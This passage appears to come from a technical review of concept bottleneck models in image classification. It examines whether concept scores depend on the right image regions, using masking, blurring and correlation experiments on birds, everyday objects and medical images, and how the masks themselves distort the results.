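A single edited picture doesn't reveal the cause, so another experiment compared two groups of unedited test images for each pair of concepts. In one group, both concepts were present or both were absent. In the other, only one was present. If the model recognises each concept separately, balanced accuracy should be about the same in both groups. For strongly correlated pairs on CUB, accuracy was lower when only one concept was present. For pairs with a strong negative correlation, it was lower when both were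 present or both were absent.

Nothing was hidden in these pictures, so the result suggests that the model relies on correlated concepts even when the concept itself is visible. Part of the gap may instead come from the labels, since the most correlated pairs include "blue forehead" and "blue crown", and a bird with only one of these is hard to label as well as to classify.

The comparison can also identify the wrong concept as the problem. On a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images of each kind. For one of those pairs, the digits 1 and 2 on speed signs, the comparison suggested that the model had trouble with the 2. But removing the 1 from a sign barely changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the model relied on combinations of features that pairwise correlations don't capture.

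A more controlled experiment used computer-generated scenes containing two to four solid shapes. It varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together in training, then tested the model on scenes in which the shapes appeared independently. Accuracy stayed high for the torus at every correlation but fell for the icosphere once the correlation reached about 0.9. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. It had learned the shape that was easier to recognise and used it to predict both. The gap in accuracy varied between pairs. After training on scenes where cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy was 66.1% for cubes and 78.4% for spheres.

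Removing the icosphere from the scene exposed the problem, which an ordinary test set with the same correlations as the training set had missed. This tests the same thing as masking the icosphere, but the researchers didn't need a mask because they could generate the same scene again without the object.

The threshold of 0.9 is high, and only 119 of the roughly 5,100 CUB pairs in the study had a correlation above 0.6. This counts against attributing every residual prediction to a single correlated concept. The threshold may be lower for CUB, though. It fell when the researchers trained on fewer than their original 10,000 generated scenes, and CUB has fewer than 5,000 training photographs, which are also far more varied. Many weak correlations can also add up, as the theorem describes for independent concepts.

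Giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two shapes raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

Raman and colleagues approached the same question by varying the number of concept combinations in the training set. A combination is a complete list of concept values, such as "square on the left, triangle on the right". They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the combinations in the original training data. If networks exploit correlations, more combinations should help, because each new one breaks up some accidental pairing. They measured the effect with a score they call "locality intervention". For an image x it is

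(1/k) · Σⱼ max | g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ |

where x′ ranges over all images in the dataset that have the same label as x for concept j. The score is low if a concept's prediction stays the same however much the rest of the picture changes. With half of the combinations, it fell to 0.06 on synthetic images with eight shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO. On all three datasets, more combinations gave lower scores.

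The paper presents this as a test of changes outside the concept region, but the formula as printed requires only that the label of concept j stay the same, so the region itself can change too. Two photographs labelled "white tail" may show tails of different sizes or in different light, or only one may show a tail. Even a predictor with perfect locality could give them different predictions. The problem is probably small for the synthetic images, where the squares look similar, but on photographs the test score mixes dependence on context with ordinary variation in the concept's appearance. The test score is also the largest difference over the whole dataset, so one odd photograph can determine it.

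Another weakness of the experiment is that removing combinations also removes training images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data and not from its variety. On CUB with the usual class-level labels, each species has its own combination, so training on half of the combinations means training on about half of the species. Adding species loosens the link between belly and tail, but the link between a species and its concepts stays perfect.

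### Recognising the species and recalling its concepts

With class-level labels, the species determines every concept label, so it is a better basis for prediction than any single concept. When a training photograph doesn't show the tail, the model can match the tail label only by using the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues suggest this as a reason their model could predict a masked tail, for example by inferring its colour from the chest. Covering the tail in a test therefore gives the model a kind of picture it has already learned to handle.

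Class-level and per-image labels agree 82% of the time, so a predictor that perfectly reproduced what the crowd worker reported for each photograph would score about 82% against the class-level labels. Trained bottleneck and embedding models score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image.

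Their appendix complicates this. Workers disagreed with the class-level labels on about 18 of every 100 image–concept pairs. In about 12 of those (64 to 65%), the worker reported a concept that the label marks as absent. In the other 6 or so, the worker did not report a concept that the label marks as present, and only these can involve concepts that are out of view. A model with 95% accuracy differs from the class-level labels on only about 5 pairs in 100, so it must match the label in at least 13 of the 18 disagreements. These include at least 7 of the 12 pairs in which the model has to predict that a colour or pattern is absent even though a worker reported seeing it.

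Some of those people were wrong, and a good predictor could correctly side with the majority against a mistaken individual. Saralajew and colleagues argue that noise is not the main problem, because agreement rises only to about 84% for the pairs in which workers were most certain. But workers can be certain and still wrong, for example when they label a rufous belly red. The 82% figure is better treated as a rough marker than as a strict ceiling on how well a model can predict concepts from their own evidence. Above that marker, species recognition becomes a likely explanation.

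A CEM trained on class-level labels matched 94.9% of those labels but only 81.2% of the per-image labels. A model that looked up the species' labels would match about 82% of the per-image labels. This adds to the evidence that the CEM infers concepts from the species, but it isn't conclusive, since a CEM trained directly on the per-image labels matched only 79.8% of them.

The most direct evidence comes from a model that computes each concept score from one patch, 33 pixels wide, of an image 224 pixels wide. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay near the right part of the bird. After training on class-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model was predicting bodies, wings and tails mostly from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. With per-image labels, the figures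 were 59%, 46% and 8%. The architecture was the same, so the difference comes from the labels. Small patches limit how much of the image each score can depend on, but a single patch of the head may be enough to recognise the species.

This species shortcut needs class-level labels, which COCO doesn't have. If a model still predicts "has bowl" for a COCO image after the bowl is masked, the prediction has to come from other objects, the setting, or a part of the bowl that the mask missed.

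### When inferring a hidden concept is sound

Inferring a bird's tail colour from its body can be good reasoning. Ordinary training rewards this inference, because the score that minimises the usual concept loss is the probability of the concept given everything in the picture. If 95% of white-bellied birds have white tails and the tail is out of view, the right "white tail" score for a white-bellied bird is 0.95. Predicting the base rate of white tails instead would discard the information from the belly.

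Now suppose the bird has a white belly and a visible, plainly black tail. A model that weighs the evidence properly outputs a score near 0, while a model that relies on the belly still outputs 0.95. The two models give the same score when a mask covers the tail. A correct residual prediction therefore shows that the model can predict the concept without seeing the tail, but not whether it ignores a visible tail. Testing this requires pictures in which the tail and the body conflict. Heidemann and colleagues' results on concept pairs where only one concept is present are evidence of this kind, and they suggest that context sometimes overrides visible evidence on CUB.

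Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, makes a broader case for letting models use information beyond their concepts. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If "scales" is missing from the list, for instance, a model restricted to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign under two conditions. "Sufficiency" requires that the extra part of the representation, R, supply what the image X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C:

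I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about Y once C is known. "Localization" requires that whatever a concept contributes to the label sit in the component that changes when a person corrects that concept.

The accompanying experiment used only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A bottleneck model trained independently on those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled values in addition to the 22 concept scores identified 73.3%. Its concept scores were almost as good as the first model's at separating present from absent concepts. It also still responded well to corrections, which required an extra training term that penalises label errors made when all the concepts have their true values. This is strong evidence that a model can use extra information and remain correctable.

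The experiment does not show that a "white tail" score may rest on the belly. This model keeps the extra information separate, next to the concept scores. Localization refers to where information sits in the representation, not where in the image it comes from. If belly and tail always match in the data, a tail score computed from the belly carries exactly the same information as one computed from the tail, and it can satisfy both conditions. None of the experiment's measures (concept quality, response to corrections, the weights of the label predictor) involves the pixels behind a score. A proxy cue is a kind of shortcut, and Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a legitimate concern that affects neural networks in general.

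The argument from incompleteness also depends on which labels are used. With all 112 class-level concepts, CUB is complete because each species has its own profile. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete, which is true with per-image labels, since their best classifier identified the species from the true per-image concepts only 37.5% of the time. So missing concepts can't justify the extra information in a model trained on the full set of class-level labels, although those concepts may not be visible in a given photograph.

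Other researchers want to reduce leakage rather than place it better. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) propose one measure of how much information concepts carry about the label beyond their meaning, and another of how much they carry about each other. They find both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models and give guidelines for reducing them.

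Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found a practical limit to the benefits. They corrected the concepts of models given unusual inputs, such as images with added noise. With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. A CEM remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images, because its corrected concept vectors still carried other information from the image, which the noise had distorted. They propose a model that reduces this extra information when its concept predictions are uncertain.

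Inferring a concept from context is acceptable for a person who inspects the scores only under fairly narrow conditions. The concept must be a lasting property of the thing in the picture, such as the colour of a bird's tail. The correlation between the concept and its context must hold where the model is used, and the person must know that the score may be an inference. "Has bowl" fails the first condition if it means that a bowl is visible, because a kitchen table makes a bowl likely but there may be none in the picture. The last condition usually isn't met either, because a score of 0.95 looks the same whether the model detected the tail's colour or inferred it from context.

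When a concept's score comes from another concept's evidence, a prediction can seem better supported than it is. Someone who reads "white belly: 0.97" and "white tail: 0.95" will take them as two observations that agree. If the tail score comes from the belly, there was only one observation, and a mistake about the belly will produce a matching mistake about the tail.

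## Masking bird parts and objects in photographs

The main masking results for concept models on real photographs come from three studies, which use different masks, models and ways of counting a change.

### Black masks on birds and everyday objects

Raman and colleagues tested four kinds of concept model on CUB and three of them on COCO, training each model three times. The plain bottleneck model has a seven-layer concept predictor. The CEM computes two vectors per concept. The probabilistic model, ProbCBM, represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, which lets it express uncertainty. The label-free model uses a language model to generate the list of concepts and replaces human concept labels with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture.

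Black masks covered the area around a part's keypoint on CUB and the object's bounding box on COCO. The table shows how far a concept's score moved, on average, when a mask covered the concept's own region and when it covered another concept's region.

| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Change, own region hidden | Change, other region hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain CBM | 67.1% | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
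| CUB | Label-free CBM | 74.6% | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| CUB | CEM | 68.1% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 68.2% | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 83.9% | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO | CEM | 83.6% | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

These are changes in score, not the losses of accuracy that the paper calls them.

On birds, the plain model's predictions change by an average of 0.113 when the mask hides the relevant part, and almost as much, 0.107, when it hides the wrong part. The 0.113 is not small, because even a perfectly local predictor would average only about 0.18 on labels as unbalanced as CUB's. The masking matrix shows the same pattern for individual parts. Hiding the belly changes the prediction for the back by 0.10, and has a similar effect on the prediction for the belly itself. The matrix's diagonal does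 not stand out, whether the fill is black or the average colour of the training images.

The shape of the masks may account for some of this. A mask stops where another part's centre is nearer, so a mask on the crown leaves the forehead and nape visible, and these often share the crown's colour. A model that judges crown colour from the whole top of the head would then look less local than it is. The tail is too far from most other parts for this to matter much.

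The other three bird models hardly respond to any mask. ProbCBM's scores change by just 0.008 when their own region is masked and by 0.007 when other regions are. The second figure is the lowest in its column, but a predictor that ignored the picture would score even lower. ProbCBM may have enough evidence elsewhere in the picture to do without any single part. The published figures also can't rule out that its raw scores moved while its probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1. In either case, the table shows no sign that a score depends more on its own part than on others.

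Raman and colleagues are more hopeful about the CEM and ProbCBM, which they call a "potential panacea" for problems of locality and advise practitioners to use where possible. But they take the label-free model's near-zero gap between the two kinds of mask to imply that it relies on features outside the concept region. On CUB, the CEM and ProbCBM have the same gap of 0.001 as the label-free model, so the same conclusion should apply to all three.

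The case for ProbCBM is better on COCO. The paper states that ProbCBM's gap there is larger than the plain model's, which is true of the ratio but not of the difference (0.016 against 0.049). In ProbCBM, hiding an object changes that object's score three times as much as hiding another object does, compared with one and a half times in the plain model. The ratio is arguably the fairer measure here, because any zeros from absent objects shrink both averages by roughly the same factor.

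ProbCBM's response is weak even after allowing for the zeros that dilute its average. No score can change by more than 1, so the plain model's average change of 0.144 means that at least 14.4% of the image–object pairs have a box. Even if ProbCBM's average change of 0.024 came entirely from that 14.4%, hiding an object would change its score by only about 0.17 on average, whereas "has bowl" should fall from near 1 to near 0 when the only bowl is hidden.

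The favourable reading also relies on tests with images of artificial shapes, where deliberately chosen changes outside a concept's region affected the scores of the CEM and ProbCBM less than the plain model's. Masking gives the opposite ranking on the same kind of images. The plain model's scores changed by 0.500 under relevant masks and 0.052 under irrelevant ones, which is close to ideal when each shape is present half the time. The CEM's scores changed by 0.380 and 0.355, respectively.

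Among the models tested on photographs, only the plain model on COCO shows a sizeable difference between the two masks. This may be partly because COCO's per-image labels remove the species shortcut. Hiding a different object still changes a score by 0.095, two thirds as much as hiding the object itself. The model may use a spoon as evidence for a bowl, or a black rectangle may disturb its scores wherever it is placed. The study didn't test masks on empty background, which would have separated these explanations.

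### Deleting the boxes around present concepts

Jeon and colleagues tested models that learn without human concept labels. The models' concepts combine an attribute with a part, such as "striped blue wing", and came from the language model GPT-4o, which also judged which concepts were present in each photograph. The researchers drew boxes around the parts in 300 bird photographs and around the lesions in 100 pictures from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin disease images. For each concept present, they blacked out its box and compared the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after.

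They compared three models. The first is the label-free model already described. The second, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to decide which concepts are in each training picture. The third, their own locality-aware model (LCBM), has an additional training signal about where concepts are.

To produce that signal, LCBM cuts the photograph into overlapping patches, and CLIP scores how well each patch matches the text of each concept. The model also learns a prototype for each concept, a vector that should resemble the image features found where the concept appears. It learns the prototypes by using them to predict the species, and at each position only the concepts that CLIP ranks highest (seven for the birds) can contribute theirs. The similarity between a prototype and the features at each position gives a map of where the concept seems to be. A second map shows how strongly each position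 influences the concept's score. Training penalises differences between the two maps, which encourages the score to depend on the places where the concept seems to be.

| Model | Birds: score kept | Birds: average drop | Skin: score kept | Skin: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87.2% | 0.110 | 80.9% | 0.164 |
| VLG-CBM | 90.4% | 0.086 | 88.7% | 0.104 |
| LCBM | 79.3% | 0.177 | 65.8% | 0.273 |

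LCBM's drop is about 60% larger than the label-free model's on birds and 67% larger on skin. Its accuracy is similar to that of the other models, since it identifies 75.2% of the birds, compared with 73.2% for the label-free model and 76.5% for VLG-CBM. The size of the drop and the share of the score that remained imply that LCBM's average bird score fell from about 0.85 to about 0.68, which still indicates that the concept is present even though the part is masked. On skin, the average score fell from about 0.80 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 that would favor neither presence nor absence.

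A training penalty can encourage locality but can't guarantee it. LCBM averages features over the whole picture before computing a concept score, and in a deep network the features at one position can carry information from distant parts of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues make this objection to several methods that try to restore locality through training.

They also summarise the deletion test as showing that label-free models retain 87–90% of a concept's score. This is correct for the two older models on birds, but across the study those two models keep between 80.9% (the label-free model on skin) and 98.7% (VLG-CBM on photographs of animals). LCBM, which is also a label-free model, keeps 79.3% on birds.

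VLG-CBM is trained using boxes around concepts, yet surprisingly its scores depend least on the boxed regions, for both birds and skin. The detector's boxes only determine which concepts count as present in a training picture, and nothing in training requires the model to use the image regions inside them. Better concept labels therefore don't produce local predictions by themselves.

The deletion test has no control mask, so its figures can't show whether LCBM depends more on the right region or is more easily disturbed by any black rectangle. Jeon and colleagues also mapped the influential pixels, and those maps favour the first explanation.

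The scale of the scores also makes them hard to interpret. None of the three terms in LCBM's training loss compares a concept score with a label for that concept, and the label-free model learns to match the pattern of CLIP's scores, regardless of their size. A score of 0.85 therefore may not mean an 85% chance that the concept is present. It may also mean different things in different models, although the bird figures imply similar starting scores, between about 0.85 and 0.90.

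The choice of concepts may also make the three models harder to compare. GPT-4o was instructed to treat doubtful concepts as present, so some boxes probably cover a part that lacks the named attribute. The procedure starts with the concepts that contribute most to each model's decision, so the models may have been tested on different concepts.

In the skin images, the box surrounds the whole lesion, so deleting it removes the evidence for "reddish skin" and for every other concept that describes the disease. This may be why all three models respond more strongly on skin than on birds. The skin test can therefore show whether a model uses the lesion, but not whether it distinguishes one of the lesion's features from another.

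### Blurred parts with two controls

Saralajew and colleagues blurred random regions and unrelated parts as controls, which the deletion test lacks. They tested a CEM and their own constrained model, both trained on class-level labels.

The constrained model takes a photograph cropped around the bird and scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Its main component is a BagNet, a network that computes features separately for many small, overlapping patches. Each patch is 33 pixels wide, and neighbouring patches lie eight pixels apart. For every concept, the model turns the features of each patch into a vector and measures the cosine of the angle between that vector and a learned vector for the concept. The concept score is the highest cosine found anywhere in the picture:

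s = max over all patches u of cos(zᵤ, p)

Here zᵤ is the vector for patch u and p is the learned vector for the concept. One patch supplies the whole score.

If a mask leaves the winning patch untouched, that patch keeps the same cosine, so the score, which is the maximum over patches, can't fall. It can rise if a blurred patch happens to match better. When a score drops, then, the mask must have touched the patch that supplied it. We can't infer this for an ordinary network, because each of its features can depend on most or all of the picture.

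Saralajew and colleagues built the model as a research tool and do not propose it for practical use. Its concept predictions are correct 90.4% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the CEM. A linear classifier given only the model's concept scores identifies 42.8% of the birds, while the CEM identifies 76.9%.

| Model | Range of scores | Pairs tested | Drop, own part blurred | Own part minus random | Own part minus unrelated | Class predictions changed |
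|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | −1 to 1 | 69,228 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 25,994 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

Because the two models' scores have different ranges, only the comparison between masks within each row is sound.

In the constrained model, blurring a concept's own part lowers its score by 0.437. Subtracting the contrasts from this figure gives a drop of 0.082 for blurring a random region and 0.284 for blurring an unrelated part. The random blur has little effect, so blur alone doesn't explain the drop. Blurring an unrelated part has nearly two thirds of the effect of blurring the right one, which is far too much for local concepts. By the argument above, blurring an unrelated part can lower the score only when the mask touches the winning patch. In some cases, that patch may straddle two neighbouring parts. In the rest, the score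 came from the wrong part of the bird.

Blurring the head lowers the scores of its concepts, such as "black crown", by 0.755, but blurring any other part lowers the scores of that part's concepts, such as "white tail", by only 0.135. Either the winning patch for "white tail" was somewhere other than the tail, or a second patch matched almost as well once the first was blurred. The winning patches were mostly on the head, which supports the first explanation.

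A model that restricts each score to one patch can therefore still use the wrong patch. The occlusion test covers only models trained on class-level labels. A natural next experiment would test whether per-image labels produce larger drops for tails and wings.

For the CEM, blurring the part a concept describes lowers the concept's score by 0.034, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part and 0.017 for a random region. Blurring a random region therefore produces about half of this small drop, and blurring an unrelated part of the bird produces nearly all of it, so only 0.003 is specific to the concept.

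These figures support the CEM results of Raman and colleagues, whose masks changed the scores by 0.035 and 0.034. The two studies' values are close by coincidence, because the later study averages drops over present concepts, while Raman and colleagues average absolute changes over all concepts. More importantly, both studies find that masking the right part has almost the same effect as masking a wrong one, despite using different fills and scoring methods. Absent concepts can't explain the small drop in the later study, because it includes only present concepts, whose scores could fall much further.

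Blurring lowered the constrained model's scores for head concepts by 0.755, which suggests that blurring is a strong enough test, even though most CUB concepts describe colours and a blurred white tail is still pale. The CEM may still be better at using what remains of a blurred colour, because it processes the part in the context of the whole bird.

The CEM's concept scores barely moved, but its predicted species changed in 19.4% of the tests, so the blur evidently altered the concept vectors that the label predictor receives. A person watching the "white tail" score might, for example, see it stay at 0.95 while the predicted species changed, with no way of telling why. The study reports no rate for random blurs, so it is unclear how many of these changes depend on hiding the relevant part. The small average drops in concept scores could also hide a few large changes, or rises and falls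 that cancel out.

The 29.1% for the constrained model is harder to interpret. The paper defines it as changes in the model's own class prediction, but this model's built-in label layer was never trained and performs at chance. The figure may instead refer to the linear classifier fitted afterwards. If so, hiding a part often changes the species predicted from the concept scores.

### X-rays, eye photographs and brain scans

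The skin-lesion test is the only one so far on medical images. The remaining medical studies mask the inputs of other kinds of model, which predict a finding or a measurement directly. A finding such as "fluid around the lungs" is still a named attribute with a known location in the image, so masking can test whether the model's prediction of it depends on the evidence there.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, masked parts of about 93,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained classifiers for five findings on five versions of the data: the full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, and two versions in which a rectangular box replaced the exact outline of the lungs. They then tested every classifier on every version. They scored the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a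 classifier ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5.

Models were also trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs removed. Even with the whole box around the lungs removed, the AUC was at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 and 0.72, so the margins of the X-ray must contain information beyond these three facts.

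Testing a classifier trained on full images shows what it uses when the lungs are available. For all five findings, such classifiers did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask step by step, performance for most findings fell sharply only once the mask covered most of the image.

Some of the evidence left after masking is legitimate. An enlarged heart lies outside the outline of the lungs, and effusion collects at their edge. A mask that follows the lungs exactly also preserves their shape, which is why the version with boxes matters. Pneumonia is the clearest case of a prediction that uses other evidence, because it is a disease of the lung tissue itself, yet its AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the entire image. The researchers also gave a radiology resident 75 images with the different masks to learn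 how much a person could still see.

The same procedure gave nearly the opposite result on eye photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In a collection of 1,345 photographs, classifiers trained and tested on full images had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with a box covering the disc. These classifiers seem to have had little to rely on apart from the disc. The collection is small, and a network might learn weaker cues from a larger one. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work by Hemelings and colleagues that obtained good results on eye photographs without the disc. Whether a model can classify well without the relevant region evidently depends on the images as well as the disease.

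A study of brain scans produced the ideal result. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) needed prediction tasks for which they knew where the evidence was. They took measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, and adjusted each one to be specific to its structure. They then trained networks on roughly 45,000 scans to predict the adjusted values. When they removed the corresponding structure from the scans, the networks' R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, fell to near zero.

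Each network predicted a single measurement, so the experiment can't show whether a network would use the evidence for one concept to predict another. It does show that a deep network can depend on the right region when no other region carries the same information. The fall to zero is easy to interpret because, after the adjustment, a network had no other source of information for its prediction. In the bird data, species links all the parts, so adjusting the labels in this way would remove most of what the models currently learn from context.

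*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful controls of the medical studies. The researchers asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, giving two of them only the question text. In 452 cases, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. The researchers blacked out that box, then an equal area in a corner of the image, then an equal area at an anatomically matched position. The corner mask measures the effect of the black rectangle itself, and the matched mask measures the effect of hiding comparable anatomy that doesn't contain the finding.

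The finding was present in all 452 cases, so a system that always answers "yes" scores 100% with or without a mask. One of the medical systems in the study does answer "yes" to every question. A language model that never received the images scored 91.8%. Accuracy on masked images would therefore reveal very little, and the useful measure is how often an answer changes when the mask covers the finding but stays the same when the mask is elsewhere. By that standard, some correct answers did depend on the marked region, but the systems were no more confident in those answers than in the rest. A user therefore can't rely on high confidence to identify the answers that depend on the finding.

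## What the mask itself does to the prediction

Blacking out a bird's tail removes the tail from the image and adds a black patch. The concept predictor may respond to either change, and the test measures only their combined effect. If the patch itself lowers the "white tail" score, the false drop looks like reliance on the tail. If the mask leaves some clue to the tail's colour, the false residual prediction looks like inference from the rest of the bird. If the patch shifts the scores of parts still in full view, the false effect on other concepts looks like a failure of locality.

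### Unfamiliar patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the errors caused by whatever replaces missing pixels. They blacked out squares 16 pixels wide in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. It classified a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. When a random half of every image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

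Scattered black squares resemble a crossword, so this is a harsh test. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that accuracy fell faster when they removed random squares than when they removed the most important ones first. The important squares tend to lie together, so removing them creates less of a grid pattern. A tail mask is a single patch, so it should disrupt the prediction less than these figures suggest.

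Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to concept masking. They trained networks to list the objects in COCO photographs, blacked out the people in 21,634 of them without covering the boxes around other objects, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. The lists changed more for a ResNet than for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. With the transformer, the researchers could delete the patches that showed the person instead of filling them in. Some of the ResNet's changes may reflect real use of context, since a person in the picture makes a handbag more likely. The rest are false effects of the mask on other concepts, and the experiment can't separate the two.

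Results from Raman and colleagues' artificial images are easier to interpret because the hidden shape carried no information about the others. The CEM's scores for the other shapes still changed almost as much as its score for the hidden one. Every position in the training images held a square or a triangle, so the model had never seen an empty one. The unfamiliar gap is therefore the most likely cause of the change. The same masks hardly changed the plain bottleneck model's scores for the other shapes, so models differ greatly in how much a mask disturbs them.

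Raman and colleagues assume that masked photographs stay fairly close to the training data because the mask hides only a fraction of the pixels. Their masking matrix for CUB had no clear diagonal with either black or average-colour fill, so the colour black probably doesn't explain the missing diagonal. The model's unfamiliarity with masked images still could, because both fills are flat patches in the same places. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and all three biased the ResNet in much the same way as black.

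A patch that shifts every score wherever it lands could even produce such a matrix, with no diagonal. Jain and colleagues saw something similar when they hid image regions from a ResNet. Its predictions changed at roughly the same rate whether they hid the regions an explanation method had ranked as most important or regions from a random ranking. On CUB, this general disturbance could account for much of the plain model's nearly equal changes under relevant and irrelevant masks.

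The test with growing tail masks is evidence that disturbance from the mask is not the whole explanation. Confident predictions about the tail barely changed even when the mask was a circle with a radius of 30% of the image width, which covers up to 28% of a square image. If any black patch could disturb the predictions, one that large should have done so. The test left out less confident predictions, which may be easier to disturb.

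### Colours and outlines that suggest an answer

A fill can also push a prediction towards a particular wrong answer. Under a black mask, Balasubramanian and Feizi's classifier often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for the black grouse, and it mistook the bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. In a concept model, a black patch over the tail could lower the score for "white tail" and raise the score for "black tail". The lower "white tail" score would be a false drop. If the bird's tail really is black, the patch would keep the "black tail" score high while hiding the tail, which would create a false residual prediction.

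A mask's outline can also reveal which object it covers. If a mask follows the edge of a pair of sunglasses exactly, the black patch still has the shape of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi first masked each object along its outline. They then cut the mask into four quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner of the image, which kept the area and the fill but destroyed the shape. Moving the pieces also uncovers parts of the object, so the difference in accuracy between the original and rearranged masks is hard to interpret for a single fill. They therefore compared that difference across several masking methods. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks over the object reduced the classifier's accuracy much less than a method designed to hide the outline did. The colours also helped the classifier, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks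 are usually grey.

The circles used on CUB and the boxes used on COCO don't trace the hidden part, so they reveal less about its shape. But a long, thin box beside a plate still suggests a knife or a spoon. Masks cut from COCO's traced outlines would reveal much more. In each case the error is a false residual prediction, in which the model identifies the hidden object from the mask's shape but seems to have inferred it from the scene.

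Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, tries to remove both the mask's colour and its outline. The network carries the mask along with the picture from layer to layer. Before each convolution, the method fills a strip just inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that no sharp edge appears. It sets positions that have received nothing from the visible part to zero, and the average at the end of the network includes only the remaining positions. With up to half of the squares removed at random, a ResNet-50 using layer masking still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, without retraining. Because the strip repeats the colours beside the mask, a white rump next to a hidden tail might still lead the network to predict a white tail.

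Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, adapted layer masking to find the concepts that a trained classifier has learned. They cut photographs into segments and run the network on each segment with everything else masked. In this task the segment's outline is legitimate evidence, and filling the strip around a neatly cut-out car tyre could leave a uniform patch with no tyre shape. They therefore start masking only after the first layer, whose filters are seven pixels wide in a ResNet-50 and so take in a narrow band of the surroundings.

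When the segment is a large piece of background, the band reveals the outline of the object in front. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore shrink any segment that covers more than 25% of the image by the width of the filter, though they call the scheme "not flawless". A test that hides a tail keeps nearly the whole picture, so the kept region would need the same shrinking to avoid revealing the tail's outline.

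### Blur and inpainting

Blurring avoids the hard edge and foreign colour of a black patch, but it can leave some of the evidence visible. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs, they could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. Blurring also biased the ResNet, though less than flat fills did. A concept prediction can therefore persist after blurring because some of its evidence remains, or drop because the blur itself affects the model.

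Colour survives blurring better than texture or fine shape. A predictor that uses only the tail may therefore still score a blurred tail as white, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the belly. One way to check is to blur a close-up of a tail, with no other part in view, and see whether the predictor still gets the colour right. If it does, the blur is too weak for that concept.

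An inpainting model fills the hole with generated content that fits the surroundings. The picture looks natural, which makes it less unfamiliar to the concept predictor, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a model asked to fill in a dog's missing snout may simply draw the snout again. Similarly, if white bellies usually go with white tails, the inpainting model may paint a white tail on a white-bellied bird. A concept predictor with perfect locality would then predict "white" from the painted tail, even though the inpainting model inferred that color from the belly.

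Inpainting works better for objects than for body parts. A bird almost always has a tail, so a plausible filling has to include one, whereas a table without a bowl is plausible. If the inpainted picture shows bare table where the bowl was, the correct answer to "has bowl" is "no", and a high score can't be explained by a strange-looking patch. Someone has to check the filled pictures, though, because the inpainting model may add a cup that wasn't there and change the scores of other concepts.

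### Masks that also hide the neighbours

A circular mask wide enough to cover a small bird's whole tail may also cover its belly. If the "white belly" score then falls because the belly is hidden, the test can wrongly suggest that the score depends on the tail. This false effect grows when a tester hides several parts at once.

Masking the tail can also mislead about the tail itself. Suppose the model computes "white tail" from the belly alone. A small mask over the tail leaves the score unchanged, which exposes the problem. A larger mask that also covers the belly makes the score collapse, so the model appears to rely on the tail when it doesn't.

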